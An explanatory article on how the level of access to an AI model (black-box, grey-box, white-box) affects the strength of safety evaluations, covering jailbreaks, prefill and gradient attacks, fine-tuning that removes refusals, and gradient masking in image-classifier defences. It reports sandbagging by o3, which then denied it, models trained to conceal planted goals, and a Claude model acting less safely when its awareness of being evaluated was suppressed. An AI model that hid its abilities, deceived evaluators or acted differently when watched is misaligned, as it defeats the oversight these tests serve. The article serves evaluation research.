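# When fuller access to an AI model does not give a stronger safety evaluation

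## Levels of access and the claim that more access gives a stronger test

A safety evaluation of an AI model is one or more tests of what harm the model could do and under what conditions. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes, academics and specialist organisations evaluate them from outside. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models.

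Some evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its replies, while others can inspect its internal workings and retrain it. People often rank these levels of access, assuming that more access gives a stronger test and that a model that passes the stronger test should also withstand anyone with less access. The ranking matters in practice because developers decide how much access outsiders get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only send queries.

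### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Numbers called weights define the function. Developers set them in training, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next.

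An activation is a number that a model computes on the way from input to output. Each layer of the model produces a long list of activations for every token. Unlike weights, activations change with the input. Evaluators who read them assume that a model must represent a fact internally to act on it, even if its replies never mention the fact. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) bases its white-box methods on this assumption. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property, such as deception, in the activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. Evaluators can also change activations through steering, in which they add a chosen vector and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

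Let L(x) measure how far the model is from giving some harmful reply to the input x. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how quickly L changes with each component of x. Moving from x to x − η∇L(x), for a small step size η, lowers L about as much as any step of that length can. An attacker repeats this until the model gives the harmful reply. The procedure suits images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, but there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Attackers on language models therefore use workarounds, such as searching among the continuous vectors that represent tokens and then moving to nearby real tokens, or using the gradient to guide a search over edits to the text.

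Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of new examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and an evaluator can use it to undo that training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break down the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

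### The access levels

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and listed the techniques each level allows.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model and transferred; automated searches that need no gradient |
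| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Gradient attacks; hybrid attacks; attacks on activations; interpretability; fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Information on how the developer made and deployed the model | Review of methods, training data and source code; tests designed to fill gaps in the developer's own |

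The first three levels are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate from them, so an evaluator could have the training data without being able to prompt the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They say it permits every technique in the white-box row.

Other papers define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues class "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the training that produces refusals, as black-box, while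 *Frontier AI Auditing* classes them as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, grey-box means having the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but not the model's weights. A statement that "grey-box testing found nothing" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the testers could do.

The boundary of black-box access matters most for comparing methods, and it is less clear than the definition suggests. Cywiński and colleagues call a technique black-box if it only feeds tokens to a model and samples the tokens that follow. That includes ordinary chat, but also prefills, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply. A model might refuse to reveal its secret when asked, but if its reply already begins with "My secret is:", the most likely continuation may be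 the secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also classes prefills as black-box, along with two related techniques. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the other, raw text completion, the model continues a passage of text without the chat format.

None of these techniques needs weights or activations, yet a paying customer often cannot use them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier guide for developers, described prefilling as a "unique ability" of its models. Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. In 2023 OpenAI labelled its raw completion interface "legacy" and had no plans to release new models through it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the three models it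 had offered there in 2023 as replacements for older ones. Even when a study reports that a black-box method did best, someone who has only the commercial product may be unable to use it.

Customers are losing other kinds of access too. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which commercial interfaces return output probabilities, the standard example of grey-box information. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and for at most five candidate tokens, down from twenty with GPT-4o. OpenAI also closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new jobs.

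### What the tests look for

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target behaviours on which the model complies. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search proves much less because nobody can try every input. Che and colleagues note that there are far more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model would produce.

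Evaluators use capability elicitation to estimate how much a model can do at its best. A poor score on questions about dangerous biology could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the evaluator prompted it badly, or that training has suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. To study the last case, Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly released model from Meta, and applied eight methods meant to make it "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then measured how much different attacks raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The result is again a lower bound, this time on the model's ability.

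Sandbagging is when a model hides an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test of it. Cywiński and colleagues cite a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional evaluation of dangerous capabilities and denied it when asked. Ordinary elicitation relies on the model doing its best, so detecting sandbagging requires some other sign of the hidden ability, such as a jump in performance after fine-tuning or a pattern in the activations. Researchers often practise on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw. For sandbagging, the flaw can be concealing a skill unless a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

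An alignment audit is more open-ended, since the auditor looks for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours without knowing what they are. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation and invented citations in their models, and trained the models not to confess. An audit of such a model succeeds if one of the auditor's guesses matches the planted behaviour. This check is not available for a real model, because nobody knows the answer. Lie detection is the narrower task of flagging particular statements by a model as deceptive.

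### The case for fuller access

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, been black-box. They argue first that white-box access allows stronger attacks. An attacker can use gradients to see which way to change an input, and against image classifiers this works far better than an unguided search. They regard many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box ones. Some use many queries to estimate a gradient that an evaluator with the weights could compute directly. Others rely on gradients from a different model. Several of the most effective attacks then known against GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient attack on an open model and transferring the result. This is a good argument about efficiency, but it is weaker for language models than for image classifiers, because with text the gradient is only a rough guide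 to which edit will work, a difficulty that Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

Latent-space attacks leave the text alone and alter the model's activations, which, unlike text, are continuous, so the attacker can apply the gradient directly. Casper and colleagues expect some failures to be easier to find this way because inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than individual words do. For instance, a backdoor may respond only to an obscure phrase that no tester would think to type, but the internal state that the phrase triggers may be easier to produce. They conclude that withstanding latent-space attacks gives stronger assurance about a model's worst-case behavior. However, the studies they cite as showing that this robustness carries over to ordinary inputs were on vision models.

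Casper and colleagues also argue that understanding a model's internal computation might supply some of the evidence that queries cannot, since queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can compare replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but similar replies would show only that the model treated those examples alike. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to identify the user's group from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference internally and so cannot pander to it. But the classifier might miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form, and Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect.

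The last kind of access is fine-tuning. Safety training can leave a harmful ability dormant, and a few new examples may revive it, so fine-tuning gives an evaluator another way to look for it. The result is directly relevant to models that outsiders can retrain or might steal. But Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems "even for a system that will only be deployed as a black box".

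They concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, "particularly against language models", including attacks based on evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and large-scale sampling with rejection. They also count prompts written by people, or with human guidance, among the most effective attacks on language models. But they argue that black-box and white-box methods complement each other. Black-box attacks tend to read as natural language, while gradient attacks often yield strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never find. They describe white-box access, together with thorough outside-the-box access, as necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

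The position has since appeared in proposals for regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three tiers of access. Their top tier is white-box access with comprehensive information, which they say "likely enables the most accurate risk assessments".

### Three claims

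The idea that more access gives a stronger test combines three claims, and people can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The permission claim is that fuller access allows at least as much as lesser access. An evaluator who has the weights can still prompt the model, so they lose no black-box techniques, and formalizing the argument takes little more than set inclusion. Someone running a model on their own computer can also prefill its replies, which a customer of Claude Opus 4.6 cannot. The claim assumes that evaluators at both levels of access are testing the same system. An evaluator who receives only the weights, without the released product's filters, cannot test the product.

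The method claim is that a given white-box method, used by a given team, finds at least as much as black-box methods do. This does not follow from the permission claim. A team with more access can still use every black-box method, but any particular white-box method may be poor, and a team with only a week may choose the wrong method. Charnock and colleagues list evaluation time separately from model access, and they expect evaluators with only a few weeks to find little beyond the obvious vulnerabilities. Researchers can check the method claim by running both kinds of method on the same models and counting what each finds.

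The bounding assumption, the strongest of the three, is that a model that passes a white-box test is safe against people with less access. Casper and colleagues don't go that far and write only of "greater robustness assurances". Che and colleagues come closer with an analogy from engineering, in which builders design for loads well beyond those they expect. A regulator who approves a release because a white-box test found nothing is relying on the bounding assumption, which can fail even where the method claim holds. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 90 of 100 harmful requests and handwritten prompts succeed on 60. The gradient attack is a much better method, but some of those 60 requests may be among the 10 on which the gradient attack failed.

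## What theory says about when fuller access guarantees a better result

### The inclusion argument

The permission claim has a short proof. Let B be the set of attacks that someone can run on a model with black-box access, and let W be the set for white-box access. Anyone who has the weights can also prompt the model, so B is a subset of W. Let s(a) be the harm that attack a brings out, on whatever scale the evaluator uses, and let M(B) and M(W) be the largest values of s in each set. Adding attacks to a set cannot lower its largest value of s, so M(W) ≥ M(B), which means the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one.

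Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use this ordering to check experiments on defences for image classifiers. They call the black-box threat model a "strict subset" of the white-box one. They suspect gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless for finding failures that exist, if black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks against a defence.

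The check is useful because measured results can reverse the order of the true maxima. Nobody observes M(W) or M(B). A team reports the worst result it found, which is only a lower bound on the maximum for its level of access. If the reported results are m(W) and m(B), then m(W) ≤ M(W) and m(B) ≤ M(B). Even when M(B) ≤ M(W), either reported result can be the larger one. For example, if the true maxima are 90 for white-box access and 80 for black-box access, a white-box team can report 40 and a black-box team 55.

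Fuller access does guarantee a result at least as strong if the white-box team runs everything the black-box team ran and then adds to it. But many attacks sample at random, so rerunning one may miss what an earlier run found. For these attacks, the guarantee holds only on average.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 100 possible failures, each a harmful request that some input could get it to answer. With a full budget, a gradient method finds 40 of them and a black-box method finds 55. The two methods have 30 finds in common, so 10 failures are found only by the gradient method, 25 only by the black-box method, and 35 by neither.

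| What the evaluator runs | Failures reported | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, full budget | 40 | 60, of which the black-box method would find 25 |
| Black-box method, full budget | 55 | 45, of which the gradient method would find 10 |
| Both, full budget each | 65 | 35 |
| Both, half the budget each | About 40, if finds come at a steady rate | About 60 |

The last row needs an assumption about how quickly each method finds failures. If each finds them at a steady rate and in random order, half a budget gives it an even chance of finding any failure within its range. The evaluator can then expect to find 5 of the 10 failures that only the gradient method finds, 12.5 of the 25 that only the black-box method finds, and three quarters of the shared 30, which is 22.5. The total is 40, the same as the gradient method alone and 15 fewer than the black-box method alone.

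Most searches slow down as they go on, which favours splitting the budget. If each method makes 80% of its finds in the first half of its budget, the split yields about 57 finds, slightly more than the black-box method alone. The break-even point is about 76%. An evaluator facing a new model doesn't know what share of its finds each method will make in the first half, or how much the two methods' finds will overlap.

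Suppose the evaluator runs only the gradient method, the developer fixes the 40 failures it found, and the evaluator reruns the method. The new report shows no failures, but a customer using the black-box method can still find 25.

Real attacks also overlap only partly in what they reveal. Che and colleagues tried to predict a model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when all four were input attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include attacks on activations and weights. The best combinations usually included several families of attack.

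### Blackwell's theorem

Counting failures is only part of an evaluation, because somebody must then decide whether to release the model. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proved the classical theorem on the value of information for decisions.

Blackwell compared "experiments", which are sources of information whose signals depend on the true state of the world. Suppose that in state ω, experiment P gives signal s with probability P(s|ω), and experiment Q gives signal t with probability Q(t|ω). Q is a garbling of P if someone who sees only P's signal can imitate Q by adding noise. Formally, Q(t|ω) = Σₛ M(t|s)P(s|ω), where the noise M does not depend on the state. Blackwell proved that Q is a garbling of P exactly when every decision-maker, whatever the decision, can expect to do at least as well with P as with Q.

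One direction of this result is the inclusion argument again, since someone who has P can add the noise and then act as a user of Q would. The converse is less obvious. If Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is the better source for some decision.

Complete access to the weights is at least as informative as any set of replies, because an evaluator can run the model to generate those replies. But evaluators can't interpret billions of weights directly, so they rely on what a tool extracts from them, such as a probe's score. They can't reconstruct the model's replies from that score, and they usually can't work out the score from the replies. When neither signal is a garbling of the other (a version with information removed or noise added), the probe is more useful for some decisions and the replies are more useful for others.

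The theorem also assumes that information costs nothing and that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' law and then chooses the best action. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that, among rules that distort the correct probabilities in a fixed way, Bayes' law is the only one under which more information never hurts and helps in at least one decision.

One of Whitmeyer's numerical examples translates into a release decision. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Releasing a safe model gains 20, releasing an unsafe one loses 30, and holding a model back gains nothing, so release is worthwhile only if the probability of safety is above 60%. A scan of the model's internals never raises a false alarm, but it catches only two in nine unsafe models. After a clean scan, the correct probability of safety is 56.25%, which is too low to justify release. An evaluator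 who overweights the clean scan and puts the probability at 62.5% releases the model, and loses about 1.7 on average for every model scanned. Without the scan, the same evaluator would have held every model back and lost nothing.

An evaluator who is too cautious can also do worse with the better test. Suppose an evaluator's estimate always stops halfway between the initial 50% and the correct figure. With a coarse test that moves the correct probability of safety to either 0 or 75%, this evaluator earns 5 on average. With a finer test that divides the 75% group into models at 62.5% and models at 87.5%, the evaluator earns only 4.6, because they wrongly hold back the models at 62.5%.

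### Limits on computation and attention

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, "putting resource constraints aside", stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. That assumption does not hold for an auditor who has only three weeks.

Computation is one such constraint. Shannon's information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out. In that theory, no computation on data can increase the information that the data carry about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for limited observers. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X carries about Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces the observer's uncertainty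 about Y, when the observer may use only rules in V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

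A model computes its reply from its activations, so the reply cannot carry more Shannon information than the activations do. An evaluator may still learn more from reading the reply than from applying a simple probe to the activations or looking through a list of features, because the model has already done much of the processing needed to make its internal state readable.

Readers' attention is also limited. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a reader who needs more effort to process more information and may ignore any part of what a well-meaning sender provides. If the world has only two possible states, the sender should disclose everything. With three or more, the reader may focus on the wrong distinctions, and the sender can sometimes improve the reader's decisions by withholding something. In the paper's example, a teacher prepares a student for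 an exam on which each answer is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes moderate effort, the teacher does best by leaving some of the answers vague.

This is a reason to choose carefully what an evaluation team looks at, but it does little to justify developers restricting access, because the sender's only aim in the theoretical model is to help the reader decide well.

### Conditions for a valid bound

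For a white-box test to bound what people with less access could find, five conditions have to hold.

- The evaluator tests the same system that other people will use, including its filters, system prompt and tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts it as a strength of black-box audits that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice.
- The evaluator looks for the same failure. Che and colleagues designed each attack to work on any question, so that a success would show a real capability and not one forced answer. A person misusing a model may need only one answer, which is an easier target.
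- The evaluator's search covers every input that other people may send. Most of the attacks in that study used a single turn of conversation, whereas a chatbot's users can continue for many turns.
- The evaluator actually runs the black-box methods. In the worked example, the 25 failures that a customer could still find after the repair all come from neglecting this.
- The evaluator searches for long enough, compared with everyone who will later use the system.

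The last condition is the hardest to meet. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many random queries it takes to hit a rare trigger. If one test input in 1,000 sets off the failure, an evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to see it, and 2,996 for a 95% chance. Users of a popular chatbot send that many messages very quickly.

No search over text can be exhaustive, so even an evaluator who accounts for all five conditions gets a good estimate rather than a strict bound. A strict bound requires a proof that covers every permitted input. Athalye and colleagues left two image-classifier defences out of their case study because both came with claims of provable security.

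### Failures that no input can reach

White-box attackers can also do things that no user of a closed product can do, such as editing activations, so M(W) may be far above M(B). An evaluator who finds a failure by editing internals and counts it as a risk from the product's users may overestimate that risk.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost never puts a model into an internal state that some prompt could produce. Intuitively, prompts are strings of tokens, so they could all be listed, and each gives a single point in the continuous space of activations. Shifting one of these points by a vector is very unlikely to land exactly on another.

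For the proof, they treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the model consists of smooth operations, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. An exact match therefore has probability zero for randomly initialised weights, and they argue that this remains true after ordinary training. The result covers random steering vectors and the commonly used kind, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

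In tests on three open models with about a billion parameters or fewer, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations it produces succeeded on the unaltered activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones.

However, the theorem concerns exact equality of internal states, while evaluators care about what a model writes. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt may produce the same harmful reply as steering does, but through different activations. Mishra and colleagues observed this when long prompts that got past a model's refusals moved its activations farther from the steered ones. They also leave open whether a prompt could come close to a steered state. Their statement that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour therefore goes further than their proof. Their practical advice, to report failures under steering separately from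 failures under prompting, does not depend on that statement.

A cited case from Anthropic shows how hard such results can be to interpret. A Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. Users cannot apply that steering vector, so the 8% might be an artefact of an unnatural internal state. But users do talk to the model outside evaluations, so the 8% might be closer to the truth than the standard tests. The theorem cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

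### What black-box testing cannot establish

Some formal results also favour fuller access. Srivastava considers a model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in deployment. Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs, δ their share in deployment, and L the extra harm that a trigger causes. If an evaluator samples m test inputs, any estimate of the deployed model's risk has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and 100 tests, that is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava also constructs a cryptographic trigger that no feasible amount of querying would reveal, but an evaluator who could find the relevant function inside the model and run it could generate triggers at will.

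Srivastava's positive result for white-box access is less persuasive. It gives a number of samples sufficient to estimate the risk using a probe that detects triggers, but it assumes that the probe's accuracy is known and that the evaluator has inputs drawn from deployment. A black-box evaluator with those inputs could run the model on them and average the harm. Getting within 0.05 of the true risk with 95% confidence would take about 740 inputs, by the same statistical inequality that Srivastava uses. Srivastava's formula gives more than 39,000, even with a perfect probe. The benefit comes from knowing what deployment looks like, which is outside-the-box information.

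A stronger argument for access to the weights concerns models that developers keep updating. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of undesirable replies. They call it robustly aligned, for a given set of training examples, if it stays aligned after one gradient step on those examples, whatever the size of the step. They prove that no black-box evaluation, even with unlimited queries, can certify that a model is robustly aligned.

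The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If the last part of a network is two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, then for any invertible matrix A, the weights W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ give the same outputs, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. But the gradients with respect to the weights differ, so the same training step changes the two networks differently.

For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, with W₁ = W₂ = 1 in one model and W₁ = 0.1 and W₂ = 10 in another. Both models return 1 for the input 1. After one training step of size 0.01 towards the answer 2, the first returns 1.02 and the second returns 2.00. With at least two hidden units, Bakman and colleagues can set A so that the updated network gives any forbidden output they choose. They also prove that the number of forbidden replies a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

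The theorem assumes squared-error loss, a single gradient step and an update that changes only the last two layers. It also requires that the training examples produce some error, and it excludes special cases in which vectors computed from those examples are orthogonal or parallel to those computed from the forbidden input. Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other differentiable losses. The theorem shows that fragile models exist that an evaluator cannot distinguish from robust ones by querying them, but it does not estimate how common they are.

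To show the effect in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it cut the altered Llama's share of safe replies from 95% to 9%, while the original Llama's share stayed at about 97%. The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also acknowledge that the altered models do not behave exactly like the originals before the update, as the models in the proof do, so thorough enough black-box testing might expose them.

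An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can run a more direct test by applying an update and querying the model again, but has to choose the right update. When Bakman and colleagues updated the altered Llama on school mathematics problems instead, it still gave safe replies to 92% of the AdvBench requests.

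## Image classifiers: why gradient attacks missed failures that simpler attacks found

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but the classifier gets it wrong. In a typical test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Testers report robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack. A stronger attack lowers this figure.

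The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps that follow the gradient and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Many researchers proposed defences and showed that gradient attacks failed against them. Often the defence had only made the gradient useless, and attacks that did not use the gradient, or that restored a useful one, still succeeded.

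### How a gradient becomes useless

Suppose a classifier's only input is a brightness value x. Its margin, the score for the right answer minus the score for the best wrong one, is m(x) = 4(0.57 − x). The picture has x = 0.50, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.10. The margin starts at 0.28 with a slope of −4, so the attacker raises x. At x = 0.60 the margin is −0.12, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

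Now the developer rounds the margin to the nearest tenth. At x = 0.50 it is 0.3, and at x = 0.501 it is still 0.3. The gradient is zero there and almost everywhere else, so a gradient attack doesn't move. But the classifier is no safer, because the rounded margin at x = 0.60 is −0.1. An attacker who sees only the scores can query x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, get 0.5 and 0.1, and calculate the slope of the unrounded margin as (0.1 − 0.5)/0.10 = −4.

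Gradient attacks missed these failures because of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) contrasts with real robustness. A robust model's decision boundary is farther from the picture. Masking leaves the boundary as close as before, but the gradient no longer points toward it.

### Early evidence

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their black-box attacker sends pictures to the target, records the labels it returns and trains a substitute model on the pictures and labels. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and submits the resulting pictures to the target.

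They tried this on a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The training examples had changes of up to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the attacker could make changes of 0.3, a gradient attack on the classifier itself succeeded 10% of the time, and the attack through the substitute succeeded 39% of the time. After the classifier was trained with changes of 0.3, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time at 0.3. At 0.4, the direct attack succeeded 30% of the time and the substitute attack 10%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model robust only to very small changes is a form of gradient masking.

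Masking can arise during training without anyone designing it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied models trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Such a model can reduce its training error either by becoming robust or by acquiring gradients that mislead the attack, so that the attack produces harmless images for the model to train on.

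The main example was a version of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. It misclassified 22% of unaltered photographs, and the single-step white-box attack raised this only to 26.6%. When the same attack was used to alter photographs based on a different network, Inception v4, the original model misclassified 36.3% of them. When the white-box attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate reached 64.8%. This version's gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary Inception v3, so checking for vanishing gradients would not have revealed the problem.

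This model resisted single-step attacks, so the researchers who trained it concluded that it would also resist attacks transferred from other models. That conclusion relied on the bounding assumption, and it was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues advised testers to use both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. The researchers circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially.

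Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A computer runs a network forwards to get the answer, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around shattered gradients by keeping the real defence on the forward pass and replacing it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. For a defence that compresses the picture, they computed the gradient as if the compression did nothing, since its output looks much like its input. In the rounding example, this means ignoring the rounding when calculating the slope, which gives −4 again.

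Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing and padding each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker targets the classifier's average output instead. If t is a random transformation and f is the classifier's output for a picture x, then ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], so the attacker can estimate the gradient of that average by averaging the gradients from many draws. The developers of the resizing defence had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible".

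Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds a picture through a long loop of computation, typically to clean it up before classification. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 to more than 600 million. Athalye and colleagues proposed a change of variables to avoid this problem. The attacker writes the picture x as h(z), where h produces only pictures that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation and search over z.

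Athalye and colleagues used this idea against Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version altered them enough to spoil the attack. They then went back to approximating the backward pass and succeeded 45% of the time, so they count the defence as only partially circumvented.

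| Defence | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Robust accuracy its developers reported | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of several image transformations | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

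Thermometer encoding shows why Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a sign of a faulty test. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Anyone with the weights could also have used the transferred examples, so the developers' attack had not found the worst case. With a repaired gradient, the white-box attack cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

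Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the changes succeeds less than 100% of the time.

The repaired attacks support the inclusion argument, since white-box access allowed a stronger attack than the black-box one. But finding that attack required studying each defence, and until then the standard white-box method gave a worse estimate of robustness than a simpler method. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers claimed.

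### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed specifically against that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

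The developers of the k-winners-take-all defence masked the gradient on purpose. The defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which ones are kept and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this design relies on the assumption that gradient attacks are strictly stronger than black-box ones. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the plain model and from 50% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training.

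Other failures were more mundane. One defence passed its output through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step broke the defence. Another defence, a classifier built from generative models, used so much internal randomness that it misclassified the same unaltered picture 5–10% of the time. An attacker could defeat it by submitting one picture repeatedly until it made a mistake.

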